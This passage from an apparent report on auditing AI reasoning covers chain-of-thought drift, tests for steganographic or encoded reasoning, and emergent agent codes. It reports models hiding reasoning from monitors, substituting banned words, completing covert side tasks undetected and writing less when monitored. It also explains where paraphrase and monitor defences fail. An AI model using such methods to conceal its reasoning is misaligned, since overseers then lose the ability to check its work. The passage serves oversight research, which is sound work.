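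Models released after o3 also use odd wording. Participants in the discussion of *The unintelligibility is ours* point out that METR's excerpts from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max contain words like "marinade" and "illusions". Apollo found that 0.55 per cent of GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, about 34 times the share in GPT-5, and that the foreign words often fitted the meaning of the sentence. Users also see milder oddities. People have built translators for the style of Anthropic's Claude models, and Sullivan and Koller take an example from one of them, "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means "Only owners can merge".

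Nostalgebraist and Schoen disagree about whether other developers' models would drift as far. Nostalgebraist has read reasoning from many model families, including Gemini, Grok, Qwen and Kimi, and found none of it nearly as strange as o3's. Schoen answers that their developers may have trained them to write readable English, in which case their clarity is little evidence of what happens without such training. This argument strikes nostalgebraist as impossible to refute, because its defenders can cite strange text as evidence and attribute any clear text to training.

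Claude's case supports Schoen's caution. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic trained against the chain of thought in around 8 per cent of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes. That model's reasoning therefore can't show what a model writes when its reasoning text isn't directly trained. But nostalgebraist is right that an unknown training history is not evidence of drift. Developers could settle much of the argument by disclosing which models' reasoning text they trained directly, and how.

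### Four explanations for the drift

One explanation for the drift is that when training rewards only the final answer, it gives the model no reason to write the preceding text in standard English, so words can lose their usual meanings. Sullivan and Koller prove that this kind of reinforcement learning sets no upper limit on drift, while training on a fixed set of examples does.

Sullivan and Koller also compared reinforcement learning with training on examples in three small models learning school mathematics, using five runs of each method. They cut every reasoning text at ten points and had other models guess the final answer from the part before the cut, without seeing the question. For the Llama and Gemma models, the texts were harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after training on examples. The Qwen model, which could already solve many of the problems, showed almost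 no difference. Sullivan and Koller conclude that reasoning text drifts when a model learns to do something new.

For Llama and Gemma, separate reinforcement learning runs from the same starting model also produced models that were worse at following each other's texts. A glossary made for one run may therefore fail on another. The evidence comes from very small models and one set of problems, and the guessing test also penalises a text just for giving its answer late.

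Sullivan and Koller's most worrying theorem holds that developers cannot limit drift without limiting the reward a model can earn. It depends on how they define drift. For a given question, their measure is

drift = Σ P(t) ln(P(t) / M(t))

where P(t) is the probability that people would write the text t, including its final answer, M(t) is the probability that the model would, and the sum covers every possible text. Suppose people answer a question correctly 80 per cent of the time and wrongly 20 per cent. A model that words its reasoning exactly as they do but answers correctly 99.9 per cent of the time has a drift of 0.88. At 99.9999 per cent, its drift is 2.26, and the figure rises without limit as the errors disappear, although every sentence is still ordinary English.

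The theorem therefore does not show that a more accurate model must be harder to read. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in their proof can come entirely from the answers, and they have not yet tested the theorem experimentally. DeepSeek's result is better evidence that keeping reasoning readable lowers performance.

*The unintelligibility is ours* offers a second explanation, that models are copying human shorthand. Its main example is DeepSeek V3.2 working on puzzles about the order of events named after animals. As its reasoning went on, the model dropped verbs and spaces and shortened "Dog" to "Dg". The shortened word takes two tokens instead of one, and a whole passage took 92 tokens in shorthand but 89 written out in full. This is evidence against the idea that the model invented a compressed language because DeepSeek had penalised long reasoning.

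The essay also cites a reasoning text that contains the nonsensical 也不知到 where 也不知道 ("also don't know") would make sense. The last characters sound alike, so people who type Chinese phonetically can easily confuse them. A model doesn't type, which suggests that it learned the error from hurried human notes.

Third, some odd words may serve no purpose. Reinforcement learning can make a model more likely to use words that merely happened to appear in its successful attempts. In a comment on *Towards a typology of strange LLM chains of thought*, Schoen describes a variant in which the words help regardless of their meaning, because each one gives the model another pass through its layers. The list of numbers that raised GPT-6 Astra's mathematics score may have helped in this way.

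Reasoning in ordinary words can also be unnecessary to the answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI reasoning right for the wrong reasons* (2026) describes a study in which researchers cut out much of the models' reasoning with little loss of performance. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) describes small models trained on problems paired with reasoning from unrelated problems. These models never produced valid reasoning, yet they correctly answered 82 per cent of problems of a familiar kind. A correct answer is therefore poor evidence that the reasoning before it helped to produce it, whether the wording is odd or plain.

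Finally, a word may have acquired a stable private meaning, as "watchers" seems to have done. Several of these explanations can be true of the same text, and a leftover word may later become useful. Each explanation leads an auditor to expect different things.

| Explanation | Where the odd words appear | What happens when the auditor edits them |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for standard English | More of them after reinforcement learning on new kinds of task, and different ones in each run | Depends on what the word has come to do |
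| Human shorthand | Late in long texts, in forms familiar from people's notes | Writing them out in full changes little |
| Leftovers | In loops and unrelated contexts | Deletion changes little, or any filler of the same length repairs the damage |
| Private meaning | In consistent contexts | Deletion changes the result, filler does not repair it, and the right plain-English phrase does |

### Building a glossary and testing it

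Suppose a model prepares customs declarations for a freight company, and the word "lantern" has begun to appear in its reasoning, as in "Steel fittings, two crates, lantern."

The overseer begins by counting unusual words at each checkpoint and comparing their rates with those in ordinary text. Web authors use "lantern" about 3 times per million words. The first checkpoint uses it twice per million words, and the fifth uses it 900 times, which is 300 times the web rate. This count would easily miss a familiar word used in an unfamiliar way, such as "scoreboard", so the overseer also looks for such words in a random sample of reasoning from each checkpoint.

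Next, the overseer reads 60 passages that contain "lantern" and writes down what the word might mean. Both "this shipment is expensive" and "an officer will inspect this shipment by hand" fit. Asking the model may not help. Nostalgebraist found that models seem confused when a user shows them their own odd words. Schoen objects that this shows little about whether a model can use the words while it reasons. The overseer should treat any definition the model gives as another guess.

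To tell whether "lantern" means "expensive" or "inspection", the overseer needs new cases in which only one of the meanings fits. They find 20 cheap shipments marked for inspection in the company's files and 20 expensive ones that are not. "Lantern" appears in the reasoning for 17 of the cheap shipments and 3 of the expensive ones, so "inspection" is the better guess. Both meanings might have fit a random sample of shipments, because officers tend to inspect expensive goods.

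The overseer then tests whether the word "lantern" affects what the model does. They take 100 reasoning texts that contain it, cut each one off just after the word, edit the word, and let the model continue. They record whether the model lists every item separately in the declaration.

| What the model reads | Declarations with every item listed |
|---|---|
| "lantern" | 90 of 100 |
| "an officer will inspect this" | 87 of 100 |
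| An unrelated word with the same number of tokens | 53 of 100 |
| Nothing in its place | 52 of 100 |
| "lantern", but with an unimportant word deleted elsewhere | 89 of 100 |

Deleting "lantern" makes a large difference, while deleting an unimportant word makes almost none, so the editing itself does not explain the effect. The unrelated word does not repair the damage, so "lantern" does more than give the model extra computation. The plain-English phrase works nearly as well as the original. With only 100 texts, the gap of three could be chance, but the real loss could also be up to about 12 percentage points.

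If deleting the word had changed nothing, that would not have shown that the word was meaningless, because the model might have worked out the same point again from the file. Overseers use a similar method, rewording, to look for content hidden in ordinary text, where they do not know in advance which words matter.

The last step is to check whether readers agree more than they would by chance. Two people separately sort 100 new passages by whether "lantern" refers to an inspection. One says yes to 80, the other says yes to 75, and they agree on 85. That sounds high, but two people who said yes that often at random would agree on 0.80 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 65 per cent. A standard measure, Cohen's kappa, divides the agreement beyond chance by the most there could have been:

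κ = (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) ≈ 0.57

The readers achieved a little over half of the possible agreement beyond chance. The 15 passages they disagreed on are worth rereading, because "lantern" may sometimes have a second meaning there, perhaps an automatic check by the customs office's computer.

### When a glossary is good enough

A glossary with that record is good enough to help a monitor choose which declarations a person should review. A wrong entry wastes a few minutes of the reviewer's time or lets through a case that other checks may still catch. The glossary is much less reliable for deciding what a model intended. If each entry is right 95 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, a passage with five such words has only a 77 per cent chance of being translated entirely correctly.

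The glossary is also better for detecting suspicious reasoning than for ruling it out. A model that writes "lantern" was probably taking an inspection into account, but one that doesn't may have done so using another word, or none.

False confidence often starts when a translator replaces an odd word and discards the original. Andresen, in *How AI Is Learning to Think in Secret*, cites an informal glossary in which "watchers" apparently means human overseers. In OpenAI's evidence, however, the term increasingly referred to oversight and feedback mechanisms in general. An auditor who always translated it as "human overseers" could report that a model was worrying about people when it was reasoning about an automatic grader. It is safer to leave "watchers" in the text and put the proposed meaning beside it, along with the results of testing that meaning. Readers who expect to find a meaning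 in repetitive loops usually can, so it is best to leave the loops untranslated.

A glossary also goes out of date. The meanings of o3's terms changed during training, and Sullivan and Koller's separate runs drifted in different directions, so an entry is reliable only for the checkpoint and the kind of task on which someone tested it. After each round of training, the overseer can repeat the replacement test on a small sample. If the model still lists every item in 90 of 100 cases with "lantern" but now does so in only 65 with "an officer will inspect this", the meaning of "lantern" has probably changed.

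One participant in the discussion of *The unintelligibility is ours* would like someone to train a model to translate drifted reasoning into ordinary English. Such a model could handle far more text than people can. It would need the same tests on unseen passages as a handmade glossary, because its wrong translations would read as smoothly as its correct ones.

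## Testing whether ordinary-looking reasoning carries hidden content

If a customs model writes "lantern" where the word makes no sense, its overseer knows which word to investigate. Reasoning that reads entirely as ordinary English gives no such clue, so the overseer has to test what the text does for the model and for other readers to find out whether it carries hidden content.

### What steganographic reasoning is, and what resembles it

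*Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) defines steganographic reasoning as working through one subject in text that seems to be about another. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues, 2025) adds that the text must be load-bearing, meaning the model needs those particular words to reach its result.

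Suppose a bus company has a model decide which buses to repair first, and forbids it to consider which drivers have complained to their union. The model's reasoning mentions only brakes and mileage, yet the buses of drivers who complained keep being repaired last. The model may have thought about the complaints and left them out of its text, which is called omission. Tests of chain-of-thought controllability measure how well a model can do this when told to. The model may also have compared the drivers inside its layers, without using text. Or it may have based the order on the complaints and then written an unfaithful explanation that cites brakes.

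The sentences about brakes contain no information about complaints in any of these cases. The reasoning is steganographic only if they do contain such information and the model reads them back to keep track of its comparison. Rewording the sentences could then disrupt the comparison and change the queue. If they contain no information about complaints, rewording them should not change the queue.

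GPT-6 Astra tends to write less when it knows about a monitor. In an extreme case, OpenAI instructed it to attack a decoy server, and some successful attacks at the highest reasoning effort came with no reasoning text, so there was nothing to search for hidden content.

### The trouble with comparing reasoning with innocent text

Classical work on steganography starts from a problem that Simmons posed in 1984. Two prisoners exchange messages to plan an escape, and a warden reads every message. On the usual definition, the prisoners succeed if their messages are statistically indistinguishable from innocent ones, so the warden looks for a statistical difference.

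The warden needs a supply of innocent messages for the comparison. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that an auditor of AI reasoning has no such supply. To collect innocent reasoning, the auditor would already have to know which texts hide something. Another model's reasoning is a poor substitute because normal reasoning differs a good deal between models. Even a perfect sample might not help, because researchers have built ways to hide messages in text with exactly the same statistics as innocent text.

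Auditors who look for odd text can raise false alarms, since a stray "marinade" from o3 may be a harmless leftover of training. They can also miss hidden content, since the text that carries it can look entirely normal.

### Comparing a reader who can decode the text with one who cannot

The prisoners write to each other because they want to escape, so a hidden message should eventually affect what they do. Anwar and colleagues base their alternative on this effect. They compare a receiver, who can decode any hidden content, with a sentinel, a trusted reader of similar ability who does not know the code. A model that hides its reasoning from overseers is its own receiver, because it reads back what it wrote.

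Both readers answer the same questions, once with the text and once without it. The usefulness of the text to each of them is

I_R = U_R(X, Z) − U_R(X)

I_S = U_S(X, Z) − U_S(X)

Here X is the question, with whatever background the auditor supplies, and Z is the text under test. U is the best average score a reader can reach, for example the percentage of correct answers. The letters R and S stand for the receiver and the sentinel. The steganographic gap is

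Δ = I_R − I_S

and dividing it by I_R gives the normalised gap:

Δ / I_R = 1 − I_S / I_R

When the text helps both readers but helps the receiver more, the normalised gap is the share of the receiver's benefit that the sentinel does not get.

In the bus company's case, the auditor takes the reasoning for 200 buses, half of them driven by people who complained. The model had the complaints in its input when it wrote the reasoning, but neither reader has them now. Without the reasoning, both readers guess who complained with 50 per cent accuracy. With it, the model under audit reaches 86 per cent and the sentinel 59 per cent. So I_R is 36 points, I_S is 9 points, the gap is 27 points and the normalised gap is 27/36 = 0.75. With 200 buses, chance could move the gap by about 13 points either way, so the auditor can be fairly sure that the gap exists but not of its size.

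An auditor should report the gap in points as well as the normalised figure. If a text raises the model's score by two points and the sentinel's by none, the normalised gap is a perfect 1, although the two points could easily be noise.

Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on models they had made to hide information. In one test, models used private code words while tracking a coin through a series of flips. The normalised gap was 0.92 with a sentinel that knew none of the code words, 0.29 with one that knew half, and about zero when a model served as its own sentinel. In a related test, a sentinel given more tokens to think worked out the code more often, and the gap narrowed.

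The choice of sentinel also affects the result. When the model under test was a modified GPT-4.1, sentinels based on GPT-4.1 missed less than those based on the newer GPT-5, perhaps because they shared some of its habits. A much weaker sentinel can produce a negative gap, because it may gain more from a clear text than a receiver that needed little help. The result also depends on the auditor's question. One set of partly coded texts gave almost no gap when readers had to solve a maths problem, but a large one when they had to say whether the writer had mentioned being tested.

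The measure also does not detect information that both readers can use. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarise loan applications and then decide on each one from its summary alone. In their data, the applicant's nationality determined the outcome, while an honest financial rule was right only 70 per cent of the time. The trained model was right about 90 per cent of the time, so its summaries must have carried information related to nationality. An untrained copy predicted the outcomes from the summaries equally well, at about 88 per cent, so there was no positive gap. Yet neither model could tell an applicant's nationality from the summary. An auditor who relied on the gap alone would have passed a discriminatory system, even though counting approvals by nationality would have exposed it.

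### What models have learned to hide

Skaf and colleagues trained small models on problems that require written steps, and lowered the reward whenever the reasoning contained words from a banned list. In the successful runs, the models replaced the banned words with others and kept solving the problems in the same way.

To test whether one model needed its replacement words, the researchers wrote the start of its reasoning themselves. The task was again to track a coin through a series of flips. When they inserted a fixed replacement word, whatever the coin's true state, accuracy fell from 98 per cent to about 55, close to chance. When they inserted the same opening without the word, accuracy stayed at 98 per cent, so the model was relying on the word. In another task, a model also learned to replace names that the researchers had never penalised. A developer who bans one embarrassing topic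 could similarly teach a model a more general habit of substitution.

The monitor in this study was only a list of forbidden strings. A person or another model would be much harder to evade. Schulz and colleagues call the result encoded reasoning rather than steganographic reasoning, because the text was not disguised as being about something else.

Their own study compares encoded reasoning with hiding a message that someone else supplies and with true steganographic reasoning. Each model had to answer an ordinary request. In the steganographic condition, it also had to carry out a simple calculation step by step inside the answer, and in most runs the researchers gave it a method for hiding the calculation. They tested the final answers instead of the chain of thought, so that a model's poor control over its reasoning text could not explain a failure. GPT-5-mini monitored the answers for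 anything that did not serve the request.

| How the models learned | Hiding a supplied message | Encoded reasoning | Steganographic reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and examples in the prompt | Several models succeeded unnoticed | GPT-5.5 solved more problems with it | No model did better than with no written working |
| Reinforcement learning | Learned in about 100 steps | Learned almost at once | 69% of hidden values right after 760 steps, where guessing gives 50% |
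| Training on worked examples | 300 to 2,100 steps | Under 200 steps | 900 to 10,200 steps in six of 11 pairings of model and task, and not learned in the other five |

When training on examples produced steganographic reasoning, it took 2.4 to 20 times as many steps as training to hide a message. Models that failed wrote the first few hidden values correctly and then did no better than chance, which suggests that they had worked out those few in their layers and only copied them into the text. Schulz and colleagues suspect that models struggle to decode the previous value, calculate the next, hide it and write a sensible answer all at once.

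The exception was requests whose answers involved many repetitive and arbitrary choices. On these, models learned to reason steganographically under all three methods. GPT-5.5 did so from the prompt alone and got 92 per cent of the hidden calculations right, compared with 46 per cent without written working. A large Qwen model learned to reason this way even when the researchers rewarded only its final result.

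The researchers then changed one hidden value partway through a successful model's working. If the model had been calculating everything in its layers, it should have continued with the correct values. No model did this beyond the first three or four steps. Most carried the error forward, and two lost track of the calculation altogether. Schulz and colleagues call this good but not conclusive evidence that the models were reading their own hidden text, because a sudden error is also an unfamiliar situation for a model.

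A model's ability to hide messages is thus weak evidence that it can reason in hidden form. This is reassuring, because hiding messages seems to be getting easier. In 2025, Zolkowski, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found in *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* that leading models could not hide even short messages from a monitor without extra help. This is only roughly comparable with the result from Schulz and colleagues, who supplied a method.

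The study is less reassuring about the strongest models. The researchers tested frontier models only through prompts, the weakest of their three methods, and Claude models often refused to take part. Within each setting, the more capable model succeeded. The exceptional request is also fairly ordinary, because AI agents make arbitrary choices all the time. Schulz and colleagues think monitors should examine these choices closely.

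### GPT-6 Astra's secret mathematics

OpenAI ran a test much closer to real work. It gave Astra software tasks, each paired with a mathematics problem to solve in secret. Astra had to include the numerical answer in its code without a monitor noticing. OpenAI chose problems that took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, so that it could not solve them in its layers alone, without writing out its reasoning.

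The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol could usually solve some problems when they were its only task, but it solved almost none of them when it had another task as well. Astra solved them alongside another task, but a monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions noticed every time it did so. OpenAI doubts that Astra can hide reasoning it needs for a task because of this result.

The test supports a narrower conclusion because OpenAI had told the monitor to look for irrelevant mathematics, which is easy to spot in the middle of a software repair. A monitor in daily use isn't told what subject to look for.

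Critics also object that text can be useful for a forbidden purpose without being incriminating. The bookkeeping agent that skims money, for example, can write out its sums openly, so it doesn't need steganography. If the critics are right, a model that cannot hide its reasoning may still get away with some misdeeds that it can only plan in writing, as well as those it can plan without writing.

A monitor can partly address this objection by checking whether each passage serves the assigned task, instead of whether it looks suspicious. Schulz and colleagues used a monitor that did this. If an agent assigned to fix a website starts working out train times, the passage is out of place even though nothing in it looks wrong. Such a monitor will raise more false alarms, because honest reasoning strays from the task too. It also cannot help when the assigned task and the forbidden one need the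 same text, as in the bookkeeper's case, where the overseer has to watch where the money goes.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as among the most capable models the company has tested at completing covert side tasks without detection. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. This result need not conflict with OpenAI's finding, since a side task that requires little written reasoning can go unnoticed even if the model's reasoning contains no hidden content.

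### Rewording the reasoning

The auditor's simplest test is to have another model paraphrase the reasoning and see whether performance falls. In *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do*, Roger (2025) took 10,000 correct solutions to mathematics problems from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet reword them. Roger then trained one copy of the base model on the originals and another on the reworded versions. If the original wording had contained hidden content that helped the model, the second copy should have done worse, but the two performed almost equally well.

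A reader asked how Roger could tell a model with nothing to hide from a paraphraser that had failed to remove it. Roger answered with a rough bound:

hidden contribution ≤ fall in performance / share of hidden content removed

The fall was about 1.4 percentage points. After looking at the paraphrases, Roger thought they must have broken at least a fifth of any link between wording and meaning, so that link could contribute at most 1.4 / 0.2 = 7 points. Written reasoning as a whole added more than 50 points. The bound depends on the guess of a fifth, and Roger notes that a small part of the text might account for most of those 50 points.

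Anthropic has since repeated the test on newer models. *Section 4b*, part of an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that training on original and on reworded texts gave nearly identical scores on mathematics, at about 86 per cent. The result is welcome because Anthropic had accidentally trained against this model's reasoning in some episodes. But mathematics may be a poor test for hidden content, because a penalty on reasoning text creates little pressure to disguise algebra.

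Anwar and colleagues tested the paraphrasers. They taught models six ways of hiding a signal in loan summaries, two each in the layout, the wording and the meaning. Before any rewording, the models decoded the signal perfectly with all six methods.

| Where the signal was | Decoded correctly after light rewording | Decoded correctly after heavy rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | 96–100% | 61–74% |
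| Wording | 50–84% | 38–52% |
| Meaning | 100% | 95–100% |

Light rewording, with instructions adapted from Roger's, fully removed only one of the six signals. Heavy rewording did better but damaged relevant content in 16 per cent of the summaries. In one, it turned a year's expenses into a month's, a twelvefold error. Neither did much to remove signals carried by the text's meaning, and no faithful paraphrase could, because it has to preserve that meaning.

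Either result of a paraphrase test is ambiguous. Performance may hold up because the signal survived, or fall because the paraphraser got the facts wrong. An auditor can reduce the doubt by planting harmless signals in some of the texts to see how many the paraphraser removes, and by checking a sample of paraphrases for errors. Using a paraphraser from another developer is also wise. One reader worried that Claude 3.5 Sonnet might recognise and preserve a code that its successor used, and translators raise a similar concern about private conventions.

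A more direct version of the test rewords each passage while the model is still working, so that the model reads back only the reworded text. Performance fell when Roger tried this on a small scale, but Roger had also found that cutting the text into chunks lowered performance, so the drop may be unrelated to hidden content.

### Giving the reasoning to another model

An auditor can also cut a reasoning text partway through and have a second model continue from there. Suppose the original model reaches the right answer in 90 per cent of cases and the second model in 60 per cent. The text may contain something that only the original model can use, or the second model may be worse at the task. To estimate how much of the gap comes from ability, the auditor has both models continue from plain reasoning that an engineer wrote for the same problems. If they score 88 and 80 per cent, a difference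 in ability accounts for about 8 of the 30 points, and hidden content may explain the other 22.

If a second model follows the reasoning less well than the original does, hidden content is only one possible explanation. Sullivan and Koller's separately trained models followed each other's reasoning less well even though nobody had given them a reason to hide anything. The auditor should try several second models, including a close relative of the original. A gap that persists across different kinds of capable models is stronger evidence of hidden content than a gap found with only one.

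Comparing the receiver with the sentinel reveals more than a continuation test does, because the auditor chooses the question. A continuation test on the bus company's model would show only whether other models can finish planning the repairs. The auditor tests for the forbidden information directly by asking who complained. Both readers have to answer without further reasoning, so that the score reflects what they got from the text.

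Anwar and colleagues name three conditions for using their measure. The auditor must be able to capture the text and replay it to both readers, to examine their responses without real-world consequences, and to see the effect of any hidden content within the test. Reasoning text usually meets the first two. The third fails if a model hides an instruction that it won't act on until next month. A model could also pretend not to understand its own text, which would shrink the gap between the two readers. Anwar and colleagues think this would be hard to do convincingly if the model does not know which sentinels the auditor is using.

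### How much a negative result is worth

Suppose an auditor tests 300 reasoning texts and finds nothing hidden. With a perfect test, the auditor could say with about 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 per cent of such texts hide anything. With an imperfect one, the limit is roughly

limit ≈ 3 / (n × d)

where n is the number of texts and d is the share of hidden signals that the test catches. If d is one half, the limit rises to 2 per cent, which for a system that does 10,000 jobs a day still allows 200 jobs with hidden reasoning. Planted signals give an estimate of d, but only for the kinds of signal that the auditor thought to plant. For signals in the meaning of a text, a paraphrase test may have a d close to zero, and then a negative result sets no useful limit at all.

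The calculation also assumes that the tested texts are typical of the model's real work. A model may write differently when it detects an audit, and it may hide other content even if it does not hide its mathematics. The auditor can test for specific concerns, such as whether the reasoning contains a password or a plan to disable a monitor, and report each result separately.

Negative results like OpenAI's for Astra are more convincing if hidden reasoning is also hard to learn. So far, the evidence that it is hard comes mostly from small and medium-sized models. Schulz and colleagues could not afford larger reinforcement learning runs on frontier models, and would like the developers' safety teams to do them. A developer that did could tell a regulator whether anyone has caught its current model reasoning in hidden form and how much training the model needs before it can.

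## Auditing messages that machines send each other

Two AI agents that work together can develop a code that nobody designed, even if neither is trying to hide anything. When training rewards them for a joint result and leaves them free to choose their messages, they keep whatever signals work. Researchers call this emergent communication. Nobody has documented what these signals mean, so an auditor has to infer it from how the agents use them, or oversee the agents without knowing it.

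### How a code arises without an author

In 1969, the philosopher David Lewis described the simplest case, the signalling game. A sender knows the state of the world, and a receiver has to act without seeing it. For example, suppose a depot has four loading bays, only one of which is free at any time. A camera agent sees which bay is free and sends J, K, L or M. A driving agent sees only the letter and chooses a bay. Both earn a reward if the lorry goes to the free one.

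At first, both agents choose at random and succeed a quarter of the time. Suppose the camera agent sends K when bay 3 is free, and the driving agent chooses bay 3. The reward makes each of them slightly more likely to do the same again, which makes another success with K more likely. After many rounds, each bay may have its own letter.

A perfect code gives each of the four bays a different one of the four letters, so there are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 perfect codes. All of them earn the same reward, and luck in the early rounds determines which one the agents settle on. With ten bays and ten letters, there would be 3,628,800. The agents may also settle on an imperfect code that uses J for both bay 1 and bay 2, in which case neither "bay 1" nor "bay 2" is a correct translation of J.

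*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) recounts Lewis's point that a signal's meaning is nothing more than the convention settled on by the pair using it. An auditor could not learn that K means bay 3 by studying the letter alone. A dictionary for one pair of agents may also be wrong for another pair that went through the same training.

Most experiments on emergent communication use referential games, in which a speaker describes an item to a listener. Denamganaï defines two versions. In a generative game, the listener tries to rebuild the item from the message, and the pair's score depends on how close the copy is to the original. In a discriminative game, the listener sees several items and has to pick the one the speaker described.

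The choice of game affects what the messages contain. To pick a photograph of a beaver from a pair that also includes a teapot, the listener might need to know only that the target is darker. Rebuilding the photograph takes much more detail. But scoring the rebuilt photograph does not involve comparing it with other pictures, so a message can score well while omitting the one detail that separates this beaver from a very similar one. Denamganaï treats the training of natural language autoencoders, Anthropic's method for describing activations in English, as a generative game.

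### Codes that work without resembling language

In the most famous case, from 2017, researchers at Facebook trained agents to bargain over books, hats and balls. The agents first learned from human negotiations in English. The researchers then let two of them keep learning from each other and rewarded them only for the deal they reached. Their English became garbled. One wrote "balls have zero to me to me to me" and kept repeating "to me".

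Facebook's researchers wanted agents that could negotiate with people, so they changed the training to let one agent learn while the other stayed fixed, which kept the text closer to English. News outlets reported that Facebook had shut the agents down in alarm because they had invented a secret language. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, objected that changing the settings of an experiment is not the same as shutting down an AI.

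*Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017), which Batra also worked on, examines why invented codes are so hard to read. In the experiment, one agent saw an object and another asked about two of its attributes, such as colour and shape. The objects came in four colours, four styles and four shapes, making 64 combinations. The agents had two rounds of one-symbol questions and answers. The researchers held back a fifth of the objects from training to use as a test.

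| Limits on the code | How the agents used it | Training objects | New objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 symbols for each agent | The two answers formed a serial number for the object, and the questions hardly mattered | 100% | 25.6% |
| 3 symbols for questions, 12 for answers | An answer's meaning changed between the first and second rounds | 100% | 38.5% |
| 3 symbols for questions, 4 for answers, and no memory for the answering agent | Each answer had one steady meaning for a given question | 100% | 74.4% |

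Only the last code is compositional, meaning that its parts keep their meanings when they combine, as "red" does in "red square" and "red circle". An auditor who knew the 12 words for the colours, styles and shapes could read a description of any of the 64 objects. If the agents used serial numbers instead, the auditor would have to learn all 64, because knowing 63 would not help with the last. Kottur and colleagues point out that a compositional code is only one of many that earn full reward, so agents have no particular reason to arrive at it. A developer can make a readable code more likely by giving the agents fewer symbols and less memory.

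Even a code that works perfectly may not refer to anything a person would recognise. *How agents see things* (Bouchacourt and Baroni, 2018) repeated an experiment in which a sender and a receiver looked at two photographs and the sender used a single symbol to indicate one of them. The photographs showed 463 kinds of thing. To test whether the symbols had become words for these things, the study replaced the photographs with random noise. The receiver still chose correctly 95 per cent of the time if the two agents had trained on identical photographs, and 87 per cent of the time if they had trained on different photographs of the same things. Guessing would have given 50 per cent.

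Random noise contains no objects, such as beavers, so the agents must have been using something else. When Bouchacourt and Baroni made the other noise image in each pair the target, the sender's preferred symbol changed in more than 99 per cent of pairs, which suggests that the sender was comparing the two images instead of naming what was in them. *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) suggests that agents can win such games easily by computing a kind of fingerprint from low-level features of the image, perhaps even its pixels.

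An auditor who saw the same symbol alongside forty photographs of beavers might reasonably write "beaver" in the dictionary. To test that entry, they would need pictures with the same brightness and texture but no beaver, and pictures of beavers in unusual settings.

Trained agents can also depart from the human tendency to use short words for things mentioned often, which codebreakers might rely on. In *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2019), a speaker had to name 1,000 inputs, the most common of which came up a thousand times as often as the rarest. The agents gave the most common inputs the longest messages, often the longest the game allowed. Long messages seemed to be easier for the listener to tell apart, and the game did not penalise length. When the researchers added a penalty, the agents started to use shorter messages for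 common inputs, as people do.

These experiments used small networks, and all but Facebook's started without any human language. A modern language model starts out fluent in English and can already use it to do tasks. The results are therefore better evidence that reward does not guarantee messages people can understand than they are of how quickly today's agents would abandon English.

### Matching messages by the beliefs they produce

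Translation software usually learns from parallel texts, which have the same content in two languages. Agents that invent their own code produce no such texts. *Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) instead matches messages by what a listener would believe after receiving them. An English phrase is a good translation of a machine's signal if both lead to the same beliefs about the sender's situation.

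Beliefs follow from how often a sender uses a message in each situation:

b(x | z) = P(z | x) P(x) / Σ P(z | x′) P(x′)

Here z is the message and x is one possible situation of the sender. P(x) is how likely that situation was before the message arrived, given what the listener could already see, and P(z | x) is how often the sender uses z in that situation. The sum covers every possible situation. The mismatch between a signal z and a phrase z′ is

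q(z, z′) = average of Σ b(x | z) ln( b(x | z) / b(x | z′) )

where the average runs over the contexts in which a sender might use both. A mismatch of zero means that the beliefs are identical. The method picks the phrase with the smallest mismatch.

Suppose one of two delivery robots in a hospital sends signal 52 when something is in the way. The obstacle is equally likely to be at the lift, the ramp or the door. An auditor runs the robot many times to see when it sends the signal, and records what porters say to each other in the same situations.

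| What the listener hears | Belief: lift | Belief: ramp | Belief: door | Mismatch with signal 52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal 52 | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0 |
| "The lift's out" | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0.106 |
| "Go round" | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.774 |

Porters say "go round" in 70 per cent of cases, whatever is blocked. A translator that chose the phrase people use most often in the same situation would therefore choose "go round", which doesn't convey that the lift is blocked. Belief matching chooses "the lift's out", even though porters rarely say it.

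Andreas and colleagues prove, for simplified games with rewards from 0 to 1, that a listener who acts sensibly on the translation earns at most √(2q) less than one who knows the code, where q is the mismatch between the message and its translation. For "the lift's out", the limit is √(2 × 0.106) ≈ 0.46, which is a weak guarantee. To guarantee a loss below 0.1, the mismatch would have to be below 0.005.

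"Translating Neuralese" bases translation on the beliefs a message gives its listener rather than the actions it prompts, and one of its examples shows why. One language has a name for each of three shapes, and another has only two words, "few" and "many", for the number of sides. A listener has to pull a lever marked "large" or "small" according to the size of the shape. "Many" is the truer translation of "hexagon", but in this game only "few" guarantees that the listener pulls the correct lever. A translator designed for smooth cooperation may therefore choose words that give people false beliefs. An auditor who takes over a translation layer from a product team should ask whether it was built to convey accurate beliefs or to prompt the right actions.

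In games about colours and birds, belief matching did better than choosing the most frequent phrase. In a harder game, two cars had to cross a junction without seeing each other. The researchers collected nearly 400 games between people and used some of them to build a simulated human listener, which had to decide which of two situations a message came from. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The listener was right 77 per cent of the time with human messages but only 57 per cent with translated machine messages. The agents understood each other's messages 85 per cent of the time, so the translation lost most of what those messages conveyed.

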